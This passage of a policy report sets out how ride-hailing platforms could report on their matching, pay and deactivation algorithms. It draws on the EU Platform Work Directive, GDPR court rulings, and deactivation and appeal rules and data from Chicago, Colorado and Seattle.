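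| 39 | Steps to limit personal and copyrighted material in training data | Low | Some for privacy, little for copyright |
| 40 | Model architecture | Almost none | Some: helps in choosing a test |
| 41 | Outputs of each model | High: shows what each model decides | High |
| 42 | Ongoing quests, by time and place | High | Some |
| 43 | Ongoing surges and amounts, by time and place | High | Some |
| 44 | Assessment of the impact of major changes | High | High |

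Indicators 38 to 40 resemble the documents in which AI developers describe general-purpose models, which Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite as a precedent. The indicators suit ride-hailing less well. Copyright matters when a model is trained on books and websites, but a matching model is presumably trained on trips, maps and GPS records. Knowing the model's architecture, for example that it is a neural network, doesn't help a driver. It helps a regulator a little, because an expert can read the weights in a simple scoring formula but has to test a neural network case by case.

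The Dutch foundation WIE International argues that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' personal data, according to *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its collective claim against the company. The claim covers about 241,000 drivers in the EU and Britain, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. Uber "categorically rejected" the allegations, MLex reported in *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

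Some outputs are scores that drivers never see. Ola and Uber used "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles" in allocating work and setting pay, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (the headline is wrong, since the case concerned data). If a matching model uses an earnings profile, the driver also needs to know how another model calculated it, so a report should have an entry for every score that one model passes to another.

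The biggest omission from the nine indicators is how strongly each input affects the result. In their policy memo, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues suggest disclosing these "feature importances", but they don't include them in the list of indicators. A platform could therefore name 30 inputs without revealing that two of them determine nearly every match.

### Surges and quests

A monthly report cannot show ongoing surges and quests, because most will have ended before publication. Drivers need live information for tonight's work and an archive for planning next month's. Uber's heat map already shows live surges, so the archive would add more. It should give the boundaries of each zone and the surge amount every few minutes. If the surge near a stadium averaged $19 at 10:00 pm and $8 at 10:15 on the last 20 Fridays, a driver 15 minutes away would know not to chase the $19 surge.

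Publishing the times and places of quests is not enough, because drivers in the same city get different offers. One driver told Nagaraj Rao and colleagues that the quest bonuses had stopped after a move towards full-time driving, and wondered what Uber based them on. Another could not work out why the amounts kept changing. Platforms should publish the terms of each quest, the rule for choosing who receives it, and the numbers of drivers who received it and completed it. The rule would show, for example, whether a platform saves its bonuses for drivers who might otherwise stay at home, which would explain the first driver's experience.

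Nagaraj Rao and colleagues warn that publishing surge zones may draw too many drivers into them and reduce earnings elsewhere, and that publishing incentives could make collusion easier. Publishing the archive a month late would prevent the crowding but might not prevent collusion.

### A model entry for the matching algorithm

The entry below is for an invented platform, but Uber acknowledges using most of its inputs. For example, Uber's software avoids pairing a driver and passenger again if they have had a bad experience with each other, according to Nagaraj Rao and colleagues.

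| Field | Entry on 12 October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Choose a driver for each request while keeping passengers' average wait short |
| Inputs and their sources | Minutes to the pickup (driver's GPS, traffic data); type of car (registration papers); place in the airport queue (GPS); destination filter (driver's setting); acceptance rate over the last 100 offers (offer records); tier (the tier model, which has its own entry); bad ratings between this driver and passenger (ratings) |
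| Personal data not used | Past earnings, hours worked, lowest pay the driver has accepted |
| Output | One driver for each request, who has ten seconds to answer; after a refusal, the software chooses again |
| Influence of the main factors | Minutes to the pickup 58%; tier 9%; acceptance rate 6%; type of car 4%; others under 3% each |
| What the driver can alter | Waiting place, destination filter and acceptance rate. Drivers whose acceptance rate falls from 90% to 60% get about 8% fewer offers an hour |
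| Human involvement | None in single matches. Engineers choose the purpose and inputs. Support staff can correct a driver's data, and did so 212 times in September |
| Last change and its effect | On 14 September, tier began to count for more. Over the next four weeks, drivers in the upper tiers got 6% more offers an hour and the rest 4% fewer. Passengers' average wait stayed the same |

"Relative weight" needs a definition, or each platform will choose its own. One method is to rerun a sample of past requests with one factor made equal for all the drivers the software considered:

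**influence of a factor = requests that would go to a different driver ÷ all requests in the sample**

If giving every driver the same acceptance rate sends 600 of 10,000 requests to a different driver, the influence of the acceptance rate is 6%. The percentages for different factors don't have to add up to 100, because several factors may each be enough to change the same match. The method needs records of the drivers the software passed over.

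Even if the average influence is 6%, the effect may be much larger for the few drivers who decline most offers, so the entry also gives the loss of offers for a driver whose rate falls to 60%. Most drivers will find this figure more useful than the influence percentages.

Now compare an entry that a cautious legal department might write:

> Our matching technology uses data such as location, traffic, vehicle and account activity to connect riders and drivers efficiently. Location is the most important factor. Your activity on the app may affect the requests you receive.

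A platform could argue that this description complies with Article 9 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). The description names categories of data and the main parameters, gives some idea of their relative importance, and mentions the driver's behaviour. But "account activity" could mean refusals, hours online or an old complaint, and "may affect" could mean losing 1% of offers or 30%.

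A vague description of an algorithm is almost impossible to disprove. If a report says that drivers with a 60% acceptance rate get about 8% fewer offers, a regulator with the offer records can check that figure and could penalise the platform if the true one were 25%. The reporting rules should therefore require descriptions specific enough for a regulator to show that they are false.

### What the directive requires platforms to explain

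The directive covers software that platforms use to "take or support" decisions that significantly affect the people who work through them, including decisions on access to assignments, earnings and the price of a single assignment. Because this includes software that only supports decisions, a platform cannot avoid the duty by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

For each such system, the platform must disclose that it is in use or being introduced, what kinds of decision it makes or supports, and what data and main parameters it uses, with their relative importance. It must also give the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Under separate rules for monitoring software, the platform must disclose what it monitors, why and how, and who receives the data. The required level of detail depends on who the disclosure is for.

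| Who receives the information | How much | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | A concise account of the systems used in recruitment | Before selection begins |
| Drivers | A concise account of the systems that directly affect them; full details on request | By the first working day, before relevant changes, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Full details of all relevant systems | Before use, before relevant changes, and on request |
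| National authorities | Full details | On request |

The vague entry might be acceptable as the concise account, although the directive also requires clear and intelligible language. It should not be accepted as the version for representatives and authorities, which must be "comprehensive and detailed". Platforms do not have to publish any of these documents, so researchers cannot compare platforms' accounts. A law on transparency reports could fix this by requiring platforms to publish most of what they already have to write for representatives.

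Platforms must tell drivers in advance about changes that affect working conditions, the organisation of work or the monitoring of performance. Article 9 sets no minimum notice, so a platform might tell them on the morning a change takes effect. Representatives of employed drivers have a stronger position, because the platform must inform and consult them on decisions likely to introduce automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially change their use. They may bring an expert of their choice where they need one, and if the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's proportionate costs.

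The duties in Article 9 also apply to self-employed drivers. This matters in the Netherlands, where the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected blanket employee status for Uber drivers in January 2026, according to Eurofound (2026). But representatives of the self-employed can use their rights only to protect personal data. The Article 11 right to have a single decision explained also excludes "business users" as defined in an EU regulation on online platforms, and some self-employed drivers might qualify as business users. That regulation requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters but lets them withhold details that would help people game the system (Wang, 2026, *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*).

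### The GDPR and the Amsterdam rulings

Many member states have not yet written the directive into national law, so their drivers still depend mainly on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR already contained some transparency duties for algorithms, although the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* credits the directive with the EU's "first algorithmic‑transparency duties".

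Under Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR, companies that make certain automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. They must do so when they collect the data, and again if the person asks. The duty applies at least to decisions covered by Article 22, which are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Privacy regulators treat this right as a general ban, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

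This did not obviously cover ride-hailing, since a single $15 ride makes little difference to a driver's income. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers, most of them British, against Uber and Ola. A press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the decisions that met the test: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores, and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

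In one of the cases, drivers had asked Uber about batched matching, upfront pricing and their average ratings, and Uber had supplied only a PDF with a general description of the personal data involved. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. It gave Uber one month to comply and ruled that a PDF is not the machine-readable format the law requires. WageIndicator also reports that the court reached the same conclusions about Ola, whose drivers had asked about their fraud scores, earning profiles and ride allocation. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions.

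A court order did not guarantee that drivers received an explanation. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two dismissed drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, the information they were due. The penalty of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000, equivalent to 146 days, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

Regulators have since imposed much larger penalties. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). In August 2026, it fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly for blocking accounts automatically but also for giving insufficient information about automated decisions. That case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's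 *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

### What counts as an explanation

The EU's highest court addressed this question in a case about a phone contract. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". This helped her little, and the score it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy.

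The Austrian court handling her case appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to give her a list of scores produced by the same method over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

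In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must make the explanation concise and easy to understand, however complex its system. A complex formula does not meet this standard on its own, and neither does a detailed account of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

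This suggestion suits drivers well, because most would find "with an acceptance rate of 85% instead of 81%, you would have received this offer" easier to understand and use than a formula with 40 terms. Platforms could produce such statements with the method used for the influence figures above, by changing one item of a driver's data and rerunning the match.

The Court also considered companies that refuse to explain because the answer contains trade secrets or other people's data. Such a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret. The authority or court may therefore withhold some details from a driver, but the platform cannot make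 that decision itself.

### Why a driver needs both a description and a reason

The model entry describes how the software treats drivers in general. It cannot explain a particular decision, because that depends on one driver's data and on who else was nearby. Suppose a driver is waiting two minutes from a hotel, and a request from the hotel goes to a car five minutes away. The driver has read that the time to the pickup counts most, suspects a penalty for declining rides, and asks the platform for the reason. A good answer would be:

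> The passenger asked for six seats, and our records show that your car has four. With six seats on record, you would have received this offer. Version M-41 of the matching model made the decision. You can correct the record by sending us your registration papers.

The driver bought a larger car in August, so the record is out of date and easy to correct. Car type affects only 4% of matches across the city, but it determined this one, and a general description of the algorithm could not have revealed the error.

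Many such answers would not be enough either, because they would not show whether raising the acceptance rate in future is worth the unprofitable rides required. The driver also needs the general description to judge the answer. If the platform had cited low past earnings as the reason, the driver could dispute this by pointing to the entry, which lists past earnings among the data the model does not use.

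Under Article 11 of the directive, drivers can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind the decision. For more serious decisions, such as refusing payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

It is unclear whether a driver who gets no offer has received a "decision". The software may pass over the same driver hundreds of times a week, and nobody would read an explanation for each. Wang describes the same problem among freelancers on sites such as Upwork, who gradually become less visible in searches without any single decision to challenge. Wang recommends keeping records of when a worker's ranking or eligibility changed and what work was available at the time.

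A ride-hailing platform could give each driver a monthly statement. It might show that the driver's tier fell on 3 May, that offers then dropped from 3.0 to 2.4 an hour, and that requests in the same area barely changed. The driver would then have good reason to ask about the tier. If requests had also fallen by a fifth, weak demand would be the more likely cause.

### When pay depends on who the driver is

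Pay is personalised when a platform would offer two drivers different amounts for the same ride because of what it knows about them. Uber's 5% supplement for drivers in its higher tiers is a simple case that drivers can check, but they could not check a model that predicts the lowest pay each driver will accept and sets offers only slightly above it.

Whether Uber's software does anything like this is disputed. WIE International alleges that Uber profiles drivers to set their pay and allocate rides, and that drivers don't know which data it uses or what it infers from them. The directive bans platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's health, migration status or union membership, or to process data about a worker's emotional state. It does not specifically ban estimating the pay a driver will accept, but the platform would have to disclose the main data behind such estimates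 because they would affect earnings.

The entry for the pay algorithm should therefore have three fields that the matching entry lacks:

- a plain yes or no on whether any information about the individual driver affects pay;
- each item of information that does, with the largest difference it can make;
- the effect on actual offers.

The platform can measure how a driver's personal data affects an offer by recalculating the offer with an average driver's history and everything else unchanged. This is more reliable than comparing two drivers' screens, because drivers on different streets may see different amounts for unrelated reasons, such as a longer drive to the pickup. If a driver was offered $15.00 and the recalculated pay is $15.60, the driver's personal data lowered the offer by 60 cents, or about 4%. A report could give the share of offers that personal data changed by less than 1%,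 by 1% to 5%, and by more than 5%. The monthly statement could show drivers their own total.

### A log of changes

Descriptions go out of date, sometimes without anyone deciding to change the algorithm. Many models are retrained regularly on recent data, and each retraining can change how much an input counts. An entry that is accurate in January could be seriously misleading by March. The platform may also be running experiments that the entry does not cover.

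The nine indicators include an assessment of major changes but no list of changes. A change log would fill this gap. Here are three entries for the invented platform:

| Version | Where and when | Change | Who made it | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-41 | All cities, from 14 September | Tier counts for more | Engineers; drivers had two weeks' notice | Upper tiers got 6% more offers an hour, others 4% fewer |
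| M-41.1 to M-41.4 | All cities, weekly from 12 October to 2 November | Retraining on the latest eight weeks of rides | Automatic | Influence of the acceptance rate rose from 6% to 9% |
| M-42 (test) | Denver, 9 to 22 November, 10% of requests | Software gathers requests for eight seconds instead of four | Engineers | Average wait fell by 12 seconds; no measurable change in pay |

Platforms are most likely to leave out the second entry. No engineer decided that refusals should count more heavily against drivers, but after four rounds of retraining they did, and the figure in the model entry was wrong within a month. The platform can detect such drift by running every new version on the same stored set of requests. With fresh requests, a change in the results might come from the weather or a football match. The log should include any retraining that moves a factor's influence more than a set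 amount, such as two percentage points, from the last published figure.

This threshold would also help resolve an uncertainty in the directive. Platforms must inform drivers before making changes that affect their working conditions, but Article 9 does not specify whether routine retraining counts. Drivers would soon stop reading notices sent every Monday, but without any notice, the treatment of refusals could keep changing indefinitely without their knowledge. A platform can test a retrained model on stored requests before using it, so it could warn drivers in advance about the few versions that cross the threshold.

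Experiments need slightly different treatment, since drivers who know about a test may change their behavior. The platform could log the dates, places and share of drivers or requests included when the test starts, and add the details when it ends. It should not delay the details of tests that change pay, at least in Europe, where drivers are entitled to know beforehand.

Every offer record should also include the version of the model that produced the offer. Otherwise the platform may explain a September decision by describing the software it used in November, which would not be the procedure "actually applied".

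### Measuring the effect on drivers

A log can record that a driver's tier began to count for more, but the effect on drivers' income takes longer to measure. The directive requires platforms to evaluate how automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment at least every two years, involving workers' representatives. Platforms must send the results to the representatives and, on request, to drivers and authorities. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or stopping its use.

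Two years is a long time between evaluations, because a model that is retrained every week will have gone through about 100 versions. Indicator 44 is better timed because it follows significant changes, but Nagaraj Rao and colleagues don't define "significant" or specify what to measure. A workable rule would require an assessment whenever a change is likely to alter offers or hourly earnings by at least 2% for a tenth of drivers.

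The assessment should count the drivers who lose, because an average can hide their losses. If half of drivers gain $2 an hour and the other half lose $2, average earnings stay the same. The economic consultancy Oxera, which WIE International commissioned for its claim, estimated that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data earned less per hour as a result of Uber's automated decisions, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In its British data, the share was 66.7% and the average loss was £5,337. These are preliminary estimates for one side in a lawsuit, and they come from drivers who had requested their own records. If they are right, about half of the Dutch drivers and a third of the British ones did not lose, so an average for all drivers would understate the harm to those who did.

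When a platform changes an algorithm, it should publish the shares of drivers who gained and lost and by how much, broken down by weekly hours and tier. Where it can, it should also introduce the change in some cities before others, because comparing September with October in a single city would mix the effect of the change with that of autumn.

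## Reporting deactivations, appeals and platform policies

Deactivation ends all of a driver's income from the platform at once, whereas a change to an algorithm may cost the driver a few dollars an hour. In *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026), Uber driver Gregory Hardin says he lost his account two weeks after buying a new iPhone because Uber had flagged a login from another device. He appealed at length and emailed the company repeatedly, without success.

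Nagaraj Rao and colleagues list deactivations and appeals among their seven indicators on platform policies. If platforms published only the totals, Hardin's case would appear as one deactivation and one failed appeal. Readers also need to know why the platform closed an account, for how long, and whether a person checked the decision.

### What to record about each deactivation

| Field | What to report |
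| --- | --- |
| Active drivers | Drivers who logged in at least once during the period |
| Deactivations | Blocks that last 72 hours or more, or that the platform expects to; shorter blocks separately |
| Reason | One main reason from a fixed list, such as expired documents, suspected fraud, a safety complaint or a low rating |
| Length | 3 to 7 days, 8 to 30 days, longer, or permanent |
| Who decided | Software alone; software, with a person confirming; or a person alone |
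| Place | The driver's main city |
| Appeals | Number made, decided, withdrawn and pending |
| Result | Driver reinstated because the platform was wrong; driver reinstated after fixing the problem; deactivation confirmed |
| Other returns | Drivers reinstated without a successful appeal, for example after a lawsuit |
| Time | Median and 90th percentile of days from appeal to decision, and from block to return |
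| Pay lost | Estimated loss of reinstated drivers, and how much of it the platform repaid |

The table avoids the phrase "appeals upheld", because a careless reader could take it to mean that the platform upheld the deactivation.

The field for who made the decision has three options because software and staff often share the work. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes how Uber rejected the temporary licence of Aiesha Knowles, a Chicago-area driver, as a fake. Uber's representatives told her that an AI system had flagged it, but Uber later said that a human reviewer had made the mistake. Both accounts may be correct, since Uber says that some reviews use AI but people carry out all fraud reviews. If the table showed that many drivers in the middle category later got their accounts back, a regulator could ask whether reviewers were approving whatever the software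 flagged.

Uber reinstated her within days of the television station's enquiry, and paid her an estimate of what she could have earned in the three months she was off the platform. A report can estimate such losses with a simple formula:

**pay lost = average weekly pay in the 12 weeks before the block × weeks blocked**

A driver who averaged $600 a week and was off the platform for three weeks would have lost an estimated $1,800. That estimate is too high if the driver found work on another app, and too low if the driver also lost a car after missing payments.

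Uber reinstated several other drivers after they asked the same station for help, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). If a platform counts such cases as successful appeals, its appeals process will look better than it is.

### Four percentages from the same 1,000 deactivations

Suppose a platform has 20,000 active drivers and deactivates 1,000 of them in a year. Of those, 300 appeal and 60 return.

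| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active drivers deactivated | 1,000 ÷ 20,000 | 5% |
| Deactivated drivers who appealed | 300 ÷ 1,000 | 30% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 60 ÷ 300 | 20% |
| Deactivated drivers reinstated | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 6% |

The last two figures are easy to confuse, and neither shows how often the platform was wrong. Some of the 700 drivers who did not appeal may have had a good case but missed the deadline, found other work or expected to lose. If the platform was also wrong about a fifth of these 700 drivers, it made 140 more mistakes that nobody corrected. The true number is probably lower, since drivers with a strong case are more likely to appeal, but the table can't show how much lower.

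The 5% depends on who counts as an active driver. The City of Chicago lists every driver who was eligible to give rides on at least one day in the month, even if they gave none. If the platform in the example had 40,000 eligible drivers, of whom only 20,000 logged in, it could report a deactivation rate of 2.5% instead by counting every eligible driver.

The success rate also needs a breakdown by reason.

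| Reason | Deactivated | Appealed | Reinstated | Appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expired documents | 300 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Suspected fraud | 350 | 130 | 22 | 17% |
| Safety complaint | 200 | 80 | 5 | 6% |
| Low rating | 100 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Other | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 20% |

Half of the reinstated drivers had expired documents. Most of them probably renewed their papers, so their reinstatement is weak evidence of the platform's willingness to admit a mistake. Without them, the success rate falls from 20% to 12.5%.

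A platform may not answer an appeal made in December until January. The clearest way to report appeals is to follow each period's deactivated drivers until the platform has decided all their appeals, and to update the earlier figures. Colorado instead asks companies how many reviews were requested and how many were carried out in each half-year, and the two counts may cover different drivers.

### Chicago: 30,000 drivers removed, 3.5% reinstated

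Chicago has better data on deactivations than most cities. The news site Capital & Main obtained city records of more than 30,000 drivers whom platforms deactivated between 1 January 2019 and 20 July 2026. About 3.5% of them, or a little over 1,000 drivers, had been reinstated, according to POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026), a republication of Walk-Morris's article.

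This figure is a share of all deactivated drivers, so it is comparable to the 6% in the example, not the 20%. Calculating the success rate of appeals requires knowing how many drivers appealed. If 30% did, about 12% of appeals succeeded. If only 10% did, the success rate was 35%, which would suggest that the main problem was getting drivers to appeal. The records also do not show which platform deactivated each driver, so they cannot be used to compare Uber with Lyft.

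"Reinstated" may refer to a driver's city licence rather than their platform account. Journalists at DePaul University obtained earlier city data for NBC Chicago's *‘Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless*. The data covered the chauffeur's licences that ride-hailing drivers need in Chicago. When one company deactivates a driver, the city immediately suspends this licence, so the driver can't work for any other platform either. From 2019 to 2024, 20,659 drivers lost their licences this way and 3.7% got them back. The newer figures are so similar that they probably cover licences too. If so, they may not show how many drivers got their old accounts back.

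Drivers removed in July 2026 had little time to appeal, which lowers the percentage slightly. But the rate was almost as low in the earlier data, so timing probably doesn't explain much of the low rate. In the earlier data, deactivations also rose by 1,300% in five years. Part of that increase may come from better reporting, since an organiser told NBC Chicago that companies had begun to share these data only in the past six years.

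Because platforms are linked, one doubtful complaint can get a driver banned from the whole trade. Uber deactivated Ceresa Cohran, a driver with a 4.92-star rating, in April 2024. It took her three weeks to learn that a passenger had accused her of spitting, which she denies. She switched to Lyft, but Lyft deactivated her two weeks later and told her it had no information about the incident. Her car was repossessed. She sued both companies and the city, and a settlement with Uber allows her to drive for it again.

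Chicago's data do include reasons, though some are vague. Since 2019, companies have attributed 4,131 removals, about a fifth of the total in the earlier data, to a "public safety concern not itemized" elsewhere in the rules. Knowles and Green found that alleged fraud, meaning false information or documents, accounted for just under 20% of deactivations in 2024, almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% in the first months of 2026. This might be because fraud increased, because the companies got better at catching it, or because they accused more honest drivers. The city's data do not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones. If reinstatements of drivers accused of fraud had risen just as quickly, false accusations would be the most likely explanation.

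Uber and Lyft told Walk-Morris that their appeals processes are fair and that drivers can deal with a person. Lyft said it phones drivers during an investigation and emails those it cannot reach, who can then request a call or send documents. Uber said that people review every appeal. Neither company explained in these statements why so few drivers return. In 2024, neither company would give Capital & Main its recent deactivation figures, according to The American Prospect (2024).

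The Independent Drivers Guild, a New York drivers' group, reports a far higher success rate. It says its appeals process got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in one year, or 90% of the cases it opened, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. Uber could not confirm the number and said it might include drivers deactivated more than a year earlier. The guild's rate is hard to compare with Chicago's 3.5% because it covers only drivers whose cases the guild took up, while Chicago's covers every driver the platforms removed. Even so, help from an experienced organisation may well improve a driver's chances.

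### Colorado's deadlines

Illinois passed a law in August 2026 that prepares for a new appeals process. Colorado has had detailed rules since June 2025. A company there must have a written policy that lists the violations for which it may block a driver and the consequences of each. The Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics says a policy that lets a company deactivate anyone "at any time, for any reason" is not acceptable. The company must publish the policy in six languages at least 14 days before enforcing it.

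A block of 72 hours or more is a deactivation, and a shorter one is a suspension. If a company can reasonably expect a block to last 72 hours, it must treat the block as a deactivation from the start. Suspended drivers must also receive a reason within 24 hours, but they have no right to appeal. A company could therefore block a driver for 71 hours three times, almost nine days in total, without allowing an appeal or adding to the state's count of deactivations. This is why the table above includes shorter blocks.

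Suppose a company deactivates a driver on 1 March:

- By 2 March, it must send a written notice with the reason, any steps the driver can take to put things right, and details of how to appeal.
- The driver has 30 days from receiving the notice to challenge the decision, and does so on 5 March.
- By 19 March, 14 days later, the company must review the case. It may take longer if the driver has not supplied enough evidence or if something outside its control causes a delay.
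- If it decides on 19 March that the driver did not break the policy, or has since fixed the problem, it must restore the account by 20 March.

This driver loses 19 days of work even if the driver appeals promptly and the company meets every deadline. At $600 a week, that is about $1,600, which the review procedure doesn't require the company to repay. A report should also state how often the company extended the 14-day deadline, since frequent extensions would make it rather meaningless.

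Under Colorado law, drivers can get help from a support organisation that the state certifies for three years at a time. The organisation must be led by its members, have supported drivers in Colorado for at least four years, and be free of company influence. The companies pay for it but do not choose it. Its yearly budget is limited to seven cents per ride, or $700,000 for 10 million rides, adjusted for inflation. Its staff may represent drivers without being lawyers.

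Drivers told The American Prospect that they wanted an independent body to manage deactivations and appeals. Colorado's organisation is independent, but it only argues the driver's case, and the company still decides. A driver who loses can complain to the labour division or go to court.

Colorado bans platforms from punishing drivers for lawfully refusing rides, whether by deactivating them or by giving them worse offers, so a table of deactivation reasons for Colorado should never include "declined too many rides". It is less clear whether the ban protects drivers who accept a ride and then cancel it.

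The law makes an exception for allegations of assault, sexual misconduct or other "egregious misconduct", where the company need not tell the driver the reason. The driver can still appeal, but it is hard to answer an accusation without knowing what it is. A driver accused of assaulting a passenger might have a dashcam recording of the ride, or might have been at home while somebody else used the account, but would not know which evidence to send without at least a date.

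### Removed at 48%

A company can follow all these rules and still remove a driver unfairly. In an example from the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics, a company's policy allows deactivation when fewer than 50% of customers approve of a driver. Bad reviews lower one driver's rating to 48%, and the company deactivates the driver. The driver appeals, arguing that the reviews were unfair, but the company upholds the deactivation because it was based on the rating, not on whether the reviews were fair. The division considers this consistent with the policy.

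Suppose the rating came from 100 reviews, 48 good and 52 bad. If four of the bad reviews were unfair and the company removed them, 48 of the remaining 96 would be good, or 50%, and the driver would keep the account. The law requires a company to consider all relevant information when it reviews a deactivation, but in this example the policy makes only the score relevant. A transparency report would show the case as a correct decision, with a reason, a prompt review and a confirmed deactivation.

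A 2026 Colorado law partly changes this by barring companies from counting negative ratings motivated by fraud or bias when they review a deactivation. This rule seems to take effect on 1 January 2027, judging by the dates in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Key Provisions of Rideshare Safety and Accountability Act Go Into Effect* (2026). It would help a driver who could show that four passengers had marked them down because of their race, but not one whose passengers were angry about traffic or a high fare. A one-star rating without a comment doesn't show the passenger's motive.

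Platforms should report how many drivers challenged their ratings, how many ratings the platform removed, and how many drivers then rose above the deactivation threshold. They should also publish the threshold and the number of drivers deactivated within two percentage points of it, since a few reviews could have changed the result for those drivers.

### Seattle and the European Union

Seattle's ordinance protects people who deliver food or do other work through apps. When the city adopted it, Washington State rules already protected ride-hailing drivers (Seattle City Council, 2023). The ordinance is still a useful model for a ride-hailing law because it gives workers more time and more evidence than Colorado does.

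| | Colorado | Seattle | EU Platform Work Directive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Within 24 hours after the block | Usually 14 days before it | Written reasons by the day it takes effect |
| Information for the worker | Enough to understand the reason, except after some serious allegations | The reason and the records behind it | The reasons, and a contact person to discuss them |
| Human involvement | Review of permanent deactivations | Review of all deactivations | A person must take the decision |
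| Time to challenge | 30 days | 90 days | No limit in the directive |
| Company's answer | 14 days, with extensions | Worker may sue after the first answer, or after 14 days | Two weeks |

In Seattle, companies must usually give workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them, so workers can prepare their defence while still earning. Seyfarth's *Additional Protections for Seattle App-Based Workers Take Effect On January 1, 2025* (2024) explains that the rule applies to companies with at least 250 app-based workers worldwide. An exception for "egregious behavior" lets companies remove dangerous workers quickly, according to KUOW's *Seattle becomes first in U.S. to protect gig workers from sudden 'deactivation'*.

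Seattle also requires a company's reasons for deactivating a worker to be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. But the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance* explains that until 31 May 2027 the office may investigate only whether a company followed the procedure, including whether it gave notice and access to records. Until then, a worker who thinks the reason itself was unlawful must sue. From June 2027 the office can investigate the reasons too, which would let it consider a case like that of the driver at 48%.

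Uber and Instacart tried to block Seattle's deactivation ordinance, arguing that it was too vague and violated their freedom of speech. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* reports that a federal appeals court refused to block it. The office had received questions about the law from 249 workers since January 2025, and had helped more than 30 return to their apps. It had also made companies redo the deactivation process correctly in more than 20 cases. These figures don't show what share of deactivated workers got help. The aggregated data that companies send the office every quarter might make it possible to work that out.

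The EU directive requires a human decision earlier than the American rules do. Under Article 10, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, so a platform can't block a driver automatically and offer a human review later. Under Article 11, drivers can ask the platform to review the decision. If the platform violated their rights, it must correct the decision or, where that is impossible, offer compensation. Most member states still lack national laws that put these rights into effect.

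Human reviewers can make careless decisions, as in the case of the rejected temporary licence in Chicago. An employee who approves 300 flagged accounts a day has less than two minutes for each. Platforms could report the median time reviewers spend on a case and how often they overrule the software.

### Passengers' safety and the driver's hearing

Many of these protections would be dangerous if they applied to every complaint. A driver accused of rape should not keep working through the 14-day notice period. Between 2017 and 2022, Uber received reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct from more than 400,000 trips, according to a New York Times investigation cited in KUNC's *New Colorado rideshare safety provisions go into effect this month*. Many victims never report an assault, so the true number is probably higher.

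Jenny Willford, a Colorado legislator, has said that a Lyft driver who was using somebody else's account sexually assaulted her in 2024. Some of the checks that drivers resent exist to prevent such crimes. Checking for logins from an unfamiliar phone can catch impostors, but it can also flag a driver like Hardin, who had bought a new phone. A platform could ask such a driver for a selfie or an office visit before closing the account.

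Willford went on to sponsor Colorado's 2026 safety law. Since 12 August, companies have had to start a human review of a driver within seven business days of certain complaints. The state's utilities commission must also create a process for companies to share information about deactivated drivers. This could stop a dangerous driver from moving to another app, but it could also spread mistakes, as in Chicago. The shared record should show whether the company has investigated the complaint and whether the driver has appealed, and a successful appeal should correct the record everywhere.

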